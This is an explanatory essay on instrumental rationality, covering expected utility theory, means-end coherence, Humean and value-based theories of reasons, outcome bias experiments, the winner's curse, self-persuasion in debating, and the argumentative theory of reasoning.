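# Instrumental rationality: pursuing preferred outcomes effectively, and whether that takes accurate beliefs

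## What does it mean to be instrumentally rational?

Instrumental rationality is the capacity to choose actions that systematically lead to outcomes the agent prefers. (An "agent" is anyone, or anything, that can deliberate and act.) Somebody who wants to get to Memphis and picks a road that goes there is being instrumentally rational. Philosophers treat this capacity as part of practical reason, and some treat it as the whole. Economists and decision theorists describe it mathematically, deriving an agent's choices from what she believes and what she wants. Beliefs enter into every such choice, which suggests that people need accurate beliefs to reach their goals. Whether they do depends partly on what "rational" means, which varies in this literature.

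Eliezer Yudkowsky gives one popular answer in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009), an essay for the website LessWrong that distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs". Someone who believes in a bookcase that isn't there will be disappointed when they go to fetch a book, and epistemic rationality means having fewer beliefs like that. Instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values", or steering the future toward outcomes you prefer. Yudkowsky sometimes calls this winning, but people's values include other people, so winning in this sense needn't come at anyone's expense.

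The word "rational" is useful for making general claims about which ways of thinking tend to get people what they value. An obvious complaint is that the word is redundant, since instead of saying that it's rational to eat vegetables, one could just say that vegetables are good for you. Yudkowsky agrees about the vegetables, but compares "rational" with "true". Nobody needs the word "true" to report that snow is white, but without it one couldn't state the generalisation that true models tend to predict experiments better than false ones. Because "rational" is likewise needed for generalisations about ways of thinking, the standard applies first to a way of choosing, and to a single act only as the product of one. A good decision can therefore still turn out badly.

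### A decision with numbers in it

Suppose the founder of a small company has to decide whether to launch a product. She could launch it and succeed, launch it and fail, or not launch it. Each of these is an outcome, meaning a way the world could turn out, including everything about it that she cares about. Most writers now define outcomes this broadly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The outcome "launch and fail" therefore already includes the layoffs she would have to make and her embarrassment in front of investors. Her preference ordering is her ranking of the outcomes from best to worse: success, no launch, failure.

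Decision theorists usually say such an ordering should be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. It is transitive if, whenever she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she also likes C at least as much as A. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Suppose someone would gladly swap A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C strongly enough to pay a dollar to swap back. After three trades, all of which she wanted to make, she has A again and one dollar less, and the trader can start over. Completeness is harder to defend. It isn't obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists require only that an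 agent could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking the other rules.

A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. Suppose the founder's utilities are +100 for success, 0 for no launch and −80 for failure. Changing +100 to +300 would keep her ranking the same but could change whether she should launch. A risky choice depends on the spacing between utilities as well as their order, because the possible gain has to be big enough to justify the possible loss.

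Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the spacing between utilities. The method is to offer the founder a lottery whose only prizes are success and failure, and to raise the chance of success until she is indifferent between the lottery and not launching the product. With the utilities above, she is indifferent when the chance is 4/9, or about 44%, because "no launch" is 80 points above failure and success is 180 points above it. The utilities are in effect a record of which risks she would accept. Their zero and unit are arbitrary. If we double every utility and add 50, the founder has utilities of 250, 50 and −110 and makes the same choices. For the same reason, nobody can conclude that her +100 is as much satisfaction as another person's +100.

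Real launches don't come with the odds printed on them, as lotteries do. The founder has to use her own credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is her credence that the product would succeed, then

EU(launch) = *p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × (−80) = 180*p* − 80.

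| | If it would succeed | If it would fail | Expected utility at credence 0.4 | Expected utility at credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | +100 | −80 | −8 | +28 |
| Don't launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should leave the product alone at a credence of 0.4 and launch it at 0.6. The threshold is 4/9, as in the lottery. Her desires are the same in the two right-hand columns, so only her credence changes what she should do. This is why a better credence can be worth having before she chooses.

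The standard argument for choosing by this average is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. It shows that an agent behaves as if she were maximising expected utility, for some assignment of utilities, if her preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that when she ranks three options, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. (The question that yielded 4/9 relied on this condition.) Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses her preference between them. Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in 1954 for agents who have to supply their own credences.

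Independence is the condition people most famously violate. The economist Maurice Allais described pairs of choices like the following, in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice removes the $2,400 prize from the same 66 tickets in both options, so that one pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 option. Since both options changed in the same way, no assignment of utilities can produce both choices. Yet many philosophers see nothing irrational in giving weight to certainty when it is available.

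The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility theory calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory faces four standing challenges: infinite values, goods that are difficult to compare, beliefs too vague to express as a single number, and attitudes to risk. For example, a founder who gives the worst case more weight than the theory allows might decline to launch even with a 0.6 probability of success, and it would take some argument to show that she had made a mistake.

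### Fitting together, and having a reason

Expected utility theory is a minimal account of rationality. It takes the agent's preferences and credences as given, and tests only whether her attitudes fit together. A founder who has talked herself into a credence of 0.6 in success, when her market research supports 0.4, passes this test by launching. Whether she is rational depends on whether rationality also requires her credences to fit her evidence.

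The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes two questions. The first is what would make an agent's attitudes and actions cohere. The second is what she has reason to do, or ought to do, which is what people ask when they deliberate or seek advice. A reason in this sense is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and stronger opposing considerations can outweigh it.

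Philosophers distinguish having a reason to act from acting rationally with an example from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol, and he is about to mix it with tonic and drink it. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink it, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Still, if he drinks it, his desire for gin and his belief that this is gin explain what he does, and he acts rationally relative to that false belief. Williams considered whether this explanation was enough to give the man a reason, and decided it was not. On his account, a desire gives someone no reason for an act if the belief that the act would serve the desire is false. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, because he is ignorant of some fact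 that bears on what he wants.

How we judge the man therefore depends on the standard we use. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Subjective Desire-Based Theory, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires if their circumstances were as they believe them to be, so he ought to drink. The Objective Desire-Based Theory uses the facts instead of his beliefs, so he has no reason to drink. A third standard is the available evidence, which supports drinking if the bottle has a gin label and an unbroken seal, but not if the room smells of petrol. By this standard, the overconfident founder is less rational than the man with the labelled bottle, since her own research was against her.

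The man who drank the petrol was instrumentally rational, even though drinking it fell far short of achieving what he valued, because he chose the right means for the world he believed he was in. His mistake was in his belief, and if the label was convincing, perhaps he was not to blame for that either. A single false belief can be enough to make a perfectly coherent agent fail.

### Means-end coherence

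Philosophers who study coherence have mostly focused on one small part of it, the relation between intending an end and intending the means. Roughly, an agent is means-end coherent if she intends what she believes is necessary for the ends she intends. More precisely, she is means-end incoherent if, at the same moment, she intends an end E, believes that she will achieve E only if she now intends the means M, and does not intend M.

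Without these qualifications, the requirement would wrongly count some people as incoherent. Someone who intends to go to Alaska, and knows that flying would get him there, can coherently refuse to fly if he plans to take a cheaper ship, because flying is sufficient but not necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth, and believes that she can't do it without causing pain, needn't intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she does. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A first-year doctoral student who intends to get the degree needn't intend today to hand in the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz has suggested that, with all these restrictions, the opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be quite rare.

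Accurate beliefs aren't sufficient for instrumental rationality, whether or not they are necessary. John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the only way out is through the open window. He sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. His relevant beliefs are all true, but he doesn't act on them. The man with the petrol, by contrast, has a false belief and chooses well in light of it.

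An agent is incoherent if he intends an end and believes some means is necessary for it, but doesn't intend the means. Many philosophers think rationality requires him to change at least one of these attitudes, without favouring any particular change. They call this a wide-scope requirement because it covers the whole combination of attitudes. Suppose a tyrant intends to stay in power and believes he'll manage it only if he intends to kill his rival. He can become coherent by intending the killing, revising his belief that it is necessary, or giving up the intention to stay in power. If the rule instead required anyone with such an intention and belief to intend the means, the tyrant would be required to intend the murder. The wide-scope view avoids this result, though it has other difficulties.

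It also helps to explain why means-end coherence is so much weaker than effectiveness, the tendency to bring about what one actually wants. Suppose the founder intends to launch and believes that she will do so only if she now intends to book a factory. If she doesn't intend to book one, she can repair the incoherence by forming that intention, by dropping the launch, or by persuading herself without evidence that the product doesn't need a factory. Even if she books the factory, she might be wrong about what the launch requires, as the man was wrong about the bottle. And if she's right but her credence in success is 0.4, she is coherently carrying out a plan worth −8 by her own estimate, because means-end coherence doesn't depend on how likely the end is to pay off. Expected utility does, which makes it a stricter test, but it is still calculated from whatever credences she has.

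Niko Kolodny doubts that a habit of coherence benefits people even over the long run, because they can become coherent by changing their attitudes for the worse as easily as for the better. This doubt seems fair when applied to coherence alone. An agent who resolves each mismatch they discover by changing whichever attitude is most comfortable to change will be coherent most of the time but may get very little done.

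### Taking the ends as given

All of this takes the founder's ends as given. If she preferred failure to success, the same arithmetic would apply with different numbers. David Hume gave the classic defence of exempting ends from rational criticism in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739–40. Hume argued that reasoning can discover that one thing causes another, but the discovery moves us only if we already care about one of the two. Unlike a belief, a passion isn't a copy of anything, so it can't be false. It can count as unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if we pick inadequate means through a mistake about causes, and in both cases the fault strictly lies in the judgment. Hume therefore made the notorious remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.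 Taken literally, this is more radical than most of Hume's followers want, because it leaves no way to criticise the man on the windowsill, who made no mistake about causes.

The view now named after Hume is a theory about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) formulates it as the claim that if there is a reason for someone to do something, she must have some desire that doing it would serve, and that desire is the source of the reason. The classical argument for it is that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it could move her to act, and that nothing moves anyone to act without a desire. Opponents dispute both premises. "Desire" is meant broadly here. Williams, who held a view of this kind, thought that personal loyalties and unselfish projects can supply reasons.

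Defenders of a value-based theory hold that what people have reason to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing, regardless of what they want. Their best case is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. Desire-based theories imply that he ought to press it. These theories face the same difficulty with morality in general. Many people believe that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they desire, and that if an act is wrong there must be a reason not to do it. These two beliefs cannot both be true if the Humean theory, on which reasons depend on desires, is also true. At least one of the three must be given up, and many philosophers would rather give up the Humean theory. Both camps can agree that pressing the button is the effective means to the madman's end, but they disagree about whether he has any reason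 to press it.

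## If a good decision can fail, how is rationality tied to success?

The founder who launches her product at a credence of 0.6 chooses well, because launching has an expected utility of +28 and not launching has 0. But if 0.6 is the right credence, launches like hers fail four times in ten. If hers fails, she ends up at −80, worse off than a founder who never launched. Instrumental rationality therefore can't mean getting the preferred outcome every time. The definition includes "systematically", or "reliably", because the benefit of a good way of choosing appears over many choices.

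In her case it shows fairly quickly. Suppose she goes ahead with a series of independent launches, all with these odds and stakes. After one launch, she has a 40% chance of being worse off than if she had never launched. After ten, the chance is about 17%, since she comes out behind only if four or fewer succeed. After a hundred, it is about one in a thousand. Each launch is as risky as the first, but she has more successes to offset the failures. Few people make the same decision a hundred times, but they do make hundreds of different ones, and a habit of taking good bets works in much the same way across them, as long as no single loss is big enough to stop them from betting again.

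The word "reliably" also rules out lucky wins. Suppose a million people in a poor country each pay $10 for a chance at a single $5 million prize. Buyers lose $5 each on average, so people who value every dollar equally should keep their money. Yet the only rich person in the country bought a ticket, and anyone who studied the rich to learn how to become wealthy would conclude that the answer was the lottery. People who choose rationally will do better than average, but none of them will be the richest.

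### Whose expectations count?

If the actual result is the wrong test of a decision, the obvious replacement is the expected result. That could mean the average result calculated from the founder's own credences, or the average calculated from well-founded credences, meaning those her evidence supports. For the founder who talked herself into a credence of 0.6 against her own research, the first average is +28 and the second is −8.

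Her own expectations are too lenient a standard, because she can do well by it simply by avoiding bad news. Suppose she starts with a well-founded credence of 0.6, and then a customer survey arrives that ought to lower it to 0.4. If she takes the survey seriously, she cancels the launch, and her expected utility falls from +28 to 0. If she ignores it, her expected utility stays at +28. An evening with enthusiastic friends might raise her credence to 0.9 and her expected utility to +82. None of this makes customers more likely to buy the product, and on the evidence she has, launching is still worth −8.

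Expected utility theory doesn't recommend hiding the survey. The theory compares acts using the credences she has when she chooses, and by those credences, hiding the survey won't increase sales. She wants a successful launch, and her estimate is only a tool for deciding whether to attempt one. It is a mistake to treat the estimate as an achievement, for instance by defending a ruined plan on the grounds that its expected performance was great.

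People with different evidence can have different well-founded credences. An employee of a rival company might know that a cheaper version of the product is coming out next month, and reasonably put the founder's chance of success at 0.2. At that credence, launching is worth −44. The founder's 0.6 can also be well founded, and it would be unfair to call her irrational for not knowing a competitor's secret.

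The best standard for a decision is its expected result, calculated from credences that fit the agent's evidence. This standard ties rationality to success because, when the evidence is a decent guide, things that deserve a credence of 60% happen about 60% of the time. It doesn't guarantee success, even in the long run. If somebody had filled every gin bottle in town with petrol, people with well-founded credences would keep pouring themselves petrol until they learned of the swap.

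### How slowly results reveal skill

Someone's results are easier to see than the quality of their credences, but a track record has to be surprisingly long to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose each of an investor's decisions either succeeds or fails, and deciding by coin toss would succeed half the time. Over 100 decisions, an investor with a true success rate of 55% will succeed 55 times on average, five more than a coin-tosser. But the standard deviation of a coin-tosser's total, the usual measure of how much it varies by luck, is also five. Nearly one coin-tosser in five would get 55 or more right, and nearly one skilled investor in five would get 50 or fewer.

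A longer record helps because the gap between the two grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the spread due to luck grows only with its square root. Researchers usually ask for 5% significance and 80% power. Here that means a 5% chance of mistaking a coin-tosser for someone whose success rate isn't 50%, and an 80% chance of detecting a real rate of 55%. A standard formula, which the online *One-Sample Proportion Calculator* uses, gives the number of decisions needed:

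n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

Here p₀ is the coin-tosser's rate, 0.50, and p₁ is the investor's, 0.55. The two z-values are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the chosen error rates: 1.960 for 5% significance, counting errors in both directions, and 0.842 for 80% power. This gives

n = (1.960 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.4975)² / 0.05² ≈ 783.

At one decision a week, 783 decisions take 15 years. The same formula gives very different answers for other levels of skill.

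| True success rate | Decisions needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of independent trials, each with the same probability of success, according to *power oneproportion*, a manual page for the statistics program Stata. Real careers rarely meet these assumptions. Investors gain or lose skill over time, which changes their probability of success. Ten shares bought in the same month tend to rise and fall together, so they provide less evidence than ten separate decisions would. A founder who launches three products in her life can't tell from the results alone whether she is good at deciding what to launch, and she would learn more by looking at her reasons.

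### Judging decisions by how they ended

People judge decisions by their results, and *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes when this makes sense. If we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that there were warning signs. Results can also help with later decisions. For example, drawing a red card from an unfamiliar deck is a reason to expect more red cards in it. But if we already know everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, the outcome is no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey called it outcome bias when people's ratings of the decision still depend on the outcome.

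They looked for this bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to do a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

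This probably understates the bias, because every student saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven showed the bias anyway. So did all four students who said they hadn't taken outcomes into account.

The students may have thought that the physician knew more than the description said, or had bungled the surgery. A third experiment avoided both possibilities by using gambles, with the odds stated and a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated his choice of the safe $200 lower if they learned that he would have won the gamble (9.3) than if he would have lost it (15.1). A fourth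 experiment used medical cases again, but the instructions said that the physician who made the decision never carried out the operation. Participants still predicted that physicians would be slightly more competent in future if their patients had done well. Some who defended using outcomes this way seemed to regard good luck as a trait that a doctor could have.

The last experiment is the most telling because the better decision-maker lost. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both, with $20 each if the card was red. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew a red card from the unknown deck, then switched to the half-red deck and won again. In another, the classmate drew a black card from the unknown deck, switched, and lost again. Switching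 makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red cards, but makes little sense after a red one. Yet after the wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These were small samples, but the main result has been replicated. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case in a preregistered online study of 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The difference was larger when the physician made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient did (1.76 against 0.90). The procedure may partly explain the size of the effect, since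 participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision.

Most of these participants, unlike the Pennsylvania students, thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said that outcomes definitely or probably should not count, and even this group gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. It is arguable whether "bias" is the right word for the others, since they were applying a standard they accepted. In a related dispute with Hershey and Baron, Lipshitz (1995) argued in *Judgment by Outcomes* that one can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. Still, a standard that rates the same choice on the same information as good or bad depending on the outcome is no use to someone who has to choose before knowing the outcome.

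Judging decisions by their results can also lead to worse decisions later. A founder who does this will conclude from one failed launch that she should have been more cautious, and will start turning down bets worth +28. Aiyer and colleagues mention research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn very little from it.

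### Is success a measure of rationality?

Luke Muehlhauser has argued that success in life is a weak measure of how rational someone is. He starts from what cognitive scientists call the Standard Picture, in which logic, probability theory and decision theory define rationality. On this view, rationality depends on whether a person's beliefs, values and choices are consistent. Someone can do very well by this standard and still fail for lack of money, intelligence or willpower. Rationality, like money and intelligence, therefore predicts success only when other things are equal. Muehlhauser thinks it predicts success weakly, at least at the levels of rationality that people currently know how to teach, and that inheriting a billion dollars would be a more dependable route.

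He is clearly right about the money. If a stranger gives the founder $10,000, she can reach more of her goals, but she is no better at choosing. A chess player who starts without a knight can choose well throughout the game and still lose. Ranking people by wealth or fame leaves out where they started, so the fair comparison is between what they achieve and what they could have achieved from that starting point.

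Willpower is a more doubtful item on his list. Someone who knows that she should call her investors, wants the money, and watches television instead has something in common with the man singing on the windowsill of the burning hotel. There may be nothing wrong with her beliefs or values, but instrumental rationality is supposed to mean choosing the actions that lead to what you prefer, and she isn't doing that. Intelligence is harder to place. A person can't be blamed for missing an option they were unable to think of, though missing it will harm them just as much.

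Yudkowsky worried about the opposite mistake, that people would cling to an approved way of reasoning while they kept losing, and console themselves that they had been reasonable in an unfair universe. He had in mind trading companies that collapsed and then blamed the market for doing something that shouldn't have happened once in the lifetime of the universe. His slogan "rationalists should win" came out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who rewards people for a choice that many philosophers consider irrational. Many readers took the slogan to mean that rational people always succeed. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that he should have said, more technically, that how much you are currently winning is a "sanity check" on the upper limit of how rational you can claim to have been.

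The trading companies show why such a check is useful. Suppose a founder launches ten independent products, each at a credence of 0.9, and only four succeed. If her credences were right, a record this bad or worse had a chance of about one in 7,000. It is much more likely that 0.9 was too high than that she was unlucky. If her credence had been 0.6 each time, the same record would have had a chance of about one in six, and bad luck would be a good explanation. Ten results are too few to distinguish a 55% success rate from 50%, but they can be enough to reveal extreme overconfidence.

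Taken literally, though, Yudkowsky's "maximum" is too strict. A founder whose only launch has just failed isn't winning at all, but she may have reasoned flawlessly. Passing the check doesn't prove much either, since the lottery winner passes it. The check works best when used to compare people who had similar options over a long record, which answers most of Muehlhauser's objection. If a competitor with the same money, research and customers does better than the founder year after year, luck becomes a less and less plausible explanation, and she should find out how the competitor makes decisions.

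## How does reaching preferred outcomes differ from winning debates and contests?

In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Yudkowsky uses "winning" to mean reaching the outcomes you prefer, rather than in its usual sense of beating somebody. A father who teaches his daughter chess may get exactly what he wanted when she beats him for the first time.

A contest ranks people by a rule that someone else has chosen, such as who gets the most votes or makes the highest bid. The winner has done well by that rule, but she may not have done well by her own preferences, which rank outcomes by how much she wants them.

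Suppose a woman can choose between two payments. The first gives her $5 and a rival $1, and the second gives her $8 and the rival $9. If she wants to beat the rival, she takes the first and finishes $4 ahead. If she wants more money, she takes the second, even though the rival then gets more than she does. Many people are somewhere in between. Let *k* be the number of dollars she would pay to make the rival one dollar poorer. The first option is then worth 5 − *k* to her and the second is worth 8 − 9*k*, so she should take the first only if *k* is greater than 3/8, or 37.5 cents for each dollar the rival loses. If she is fond of the rival, *k* is negative and the second option is better still.

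Expected utility theory allows any value of *k*, since it takes preferences as given. But someone who wants only the money, and takes the $5 because it feels like winning, has made a mistake by her own standards.

### The winner's curse

Winning can also cost people money even when they don't care about beating anyone. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field that is worth 100 to any of them, though none of them knows this. Each bids its own estimate of the value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 80 to 120. The estimates are right on average, but the highest bid wins, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high. Five random points divide a range into six gaps of equal average length, so the highest estimate is on average five-sixths of the way from 80 to 120, at about 113. The winner pays what it bid, so it loses about 13 on average. It avoids a loss only if all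 five estimates are too low, which happens one time in 32.

The winner of an auction often overpays, because the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gets worse as more bidders join, because the highest of many estimates tends to be further above the true value than the highest of a few.

| Number of bidders | Average winning bid | Average loss to the winner |
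|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 113.3 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 116.4 | 16.4 |
| 20 | 118.1 | 18.1 |

To avoid the winner's curse, a bidder has to imagine that her bid has already won and consider what she could infer from that. With five bidders, she could infer that the four others had probably looked at the same field and thought it was worth less. If all five subtracted 13.3 from their estimates, the winner would break even on average. They would have to subtract more to expect a profit.

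Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, looked for the winner's curse among 419 MBA students at Boston University. The students made sealed bids on four collections of small objects, including 800 pennies and a pile of paper clips that the researchers had priced at two cents each. Each collection was worth $8, but the students had to guess the value. The highest bidder would pay the bid and receive $8. The students knew how many people were in their auction, which ranged from 4 to 26.

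The students' average estimate was only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying. Even so, the average winning bid was $10.01, for a loss of $2.01. Students who were less sure of the value bid only very slightly less, and the number of rivals made no detectable difference to the bids. Bazerman and Samuelson think that people with many rivals often conclude they have to bid closer to their estimates to have any chance, when they should bid further below them.

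The effect also occurs without bad guesses like those about jars of coins. Holt and Sherman (2000), in *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, studied an auction in which each bidder sees one part of the prize's value, and the parts are independent. People who see a high number tend to bid high, so the winner should expect the part she can't see to be lower than average. Participants in the laboratory still overpaid. They knew their own part exactly but failed to consider what winning would imply about the other part.

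### Arguing for a side

Winning a debate and finding out the truth take different skills, even though debates are about what to believe. A debater starts with a conclusion and looks for whatever will persuade an audience of it, while someone trying to find out the truth needs to know which conclusion the evidence supports. A good objection to the debater's side makes it harder for her to win, but it would help her if she were trying to find out the truth. The founder from earlier needs both skills, because she has to pitch the product to investors and decide whether to launch it.

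Arguing to win may distort the beliefs people need to choose well. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested this at four international debating competitions, with 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 motions. Debaters learn the motion and their side 15 minutes before they speak, and they aren't allowed to research it. The organisers assign sides at random, so the two sides start with the same beliefs on average, as a survey at the start of each competition confirmed. Any gap that opens later must come from having to argue. The debaters also knew that the assignment was random, so they couldn't take it as a hint about which side was right.

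Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability of factual statements that would help one side if true. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. The debaters also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. Because this excluded their own debate, it measured how strong they thought that side's case was, rather than how well they expected to speak.

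Honest answers gave debaters the best chance of winning a cash prize. A debater who reported a credence *r* in a statement had a 1 − (1 − *r*)² chance of winning if the statement was true and a 1 − *r*² chance if it was false. Someone whose real credence is 0.7 has a 79% chance of winning if she reports 0.7, but only a 75% chance if she reports 0.9.

After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters proposing the motion gave the factual statements that favoured it a credence about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that proposers would win in the other rooms. An hour of debate didn't reliably change either gap. The factual gap was 5 points afterwards. The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online competitions, where the gap went from 7 points to 8. About 80% of the factual gap at those competitions was still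 there the next day. Effects were much weaker when the researchers asked debaters to divide money between charities, one of which favoured one side of the motion.

These shifts are only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies, but they were hard to get rid of. At the online competitions, where the prize for accuracy was either €5 or €50, the factual gap was no smaller with the larger prize. The confidence gap fell from about 9 points to 5, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The larger prize may also have been a weak incentive, since debaters lost only about €2 in expected winnings compared with the judges, who answered the same questions without having a side. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had less than half the factual gap of the others, but their confidence gap was just as large. Judges at the online competitions predicted both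 gaps fairly well, so the bias is known among debaters.

The gaps seem to come partly from a one-sided search for arguments. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for an estimated 44% of the confidence gap and 14% of the factual gap. When they judged the case, they didn't allow for having looked mainly for arguments on one side. Speakers whose beliefs at the start of the competition happened to fit their side also scored slightly higher, which is weak evidence that self-deception can help people persuade others.

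A 7-point gap between the sides is a shift of about 3.5 points for each. If the founder's evidence supports a credence of 0.42 in success, launching is worth −4.4 and she should cancel. Suppose preparing her pitch raises her credence to 0.455. Launching now seems worth +1.9, so she goes ahead. A shift this small changes only close decisions, where a mistake does little harm, but a bigger one could do serious harm. Schwardmann and colleagues mention financial advisers who put their own savings into the underperforming funds that pay them commissions. The evidence doesn't establish that the advisers talked themselves into believing in the funds, but if they did, they succeeded in selling them and lost money by investing in them.

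### Did people evolve to reason in order to argue?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, and Dan Sperber, a social and cognitive scientist, think reasoning is supposed to search for arguments on one side, even though this looks like a defect. By "reasoning" they mean consciously considering reasons for a conclusion, which is a small part of thinking, since people draw most of their conclusions without being aware of any reasons. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they propose that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments.

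They start from the fact that people depend heavily on what others tell them. Communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners benefit, and listeners who believed everything would soon be exploited. Listeners therefore check how far they trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. This protects them, but it also makes them reject true and useful messages from people they don't trust enough. A speaker can overcome this by giving an argument, which shows listeners that rejecting the message would be less coherent with their existing beliefs than accepting it. Speakers then benefit from skill at finding arguments for whatever they want others to believe, and listeners from skill at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

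If this is right, people should be biased when they produce arguments and much fairer when they evaluate other people's, at least if they have no position to defend. They should also reason better in groups that disagree than they do alone.

Some of Mercier and Sperber's evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most pick the E, often with the 4. The answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Only about 10% of people solve this alone, but in one set of experiments about 80% gave the right answer after working in groups.

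In the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only once someone had convinced them that their first answer was wrong, which suggests that they weren't simply copying whoever seemed cleverest. In many group experiments on problems of this kind, nobody had the right answer at first, and the group put it together from partly correct answers. Mercier and Sperber (2019), who call a later version of their theory "interactionist", add that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works.

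They also apply the theory to decisions. In one experiment, participants could choose a two-ounce chocolate worth $2, shaped like a cockroach, or a half-ounce one worth 50 cents, shaped like a heart. The cockroach was chosen by 68%, although more than half of the participants thought they would enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easier to defend as reasons than disgust is. Some participants apparently chose as if they would have to justify their choice, and took the chocolate they expected to enjoy less.

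Several psychologists and philosophers objected in commentaries published with the 2011 article. Jonathan Evans suggested that people also reason to imagine and anticipate the future, and that this might be a later use of an ability that evolved for argument. Keith Frankish made a similar suggestion about individual thinking in general. Mercier and Sperber accept that solitary reasoning may bring some benefits, but reply that if this were reasoning's main function, it would be odd for people to be so bad at checking their own conclusions and so much better at attacking other people's.

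Others doubted that people argue well, because training improves them a great deal. Mercier and Sperber answer that most studies of this training tested knowledge about arguments, such as the ability to diagram one. People can argue well without that knowledge, just as they can speak a language fluently without being able to say what a verb is. A third suggestion was that people argue to show off their intelligence. Mercier and Sperber reply that this would be a poor way to do so, because people usually offer the first passable argument that comes to mind and look for a better one only if it fails.

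These are reasonable replies, but the evolutionary claim remains difficult to test. Mercier and Sperber admit that most of their predictions also follow from other theories. They also admit that failures of reasoning are easier to publish than successes, and that reasoning probably leads to good decisions in most cases, because good decisions tend to be easier to justify. The original function of an ability doesn't limit what people can do with it, and Mercier and Sperber themselves give the example of people using their mouths to play wind instruments.

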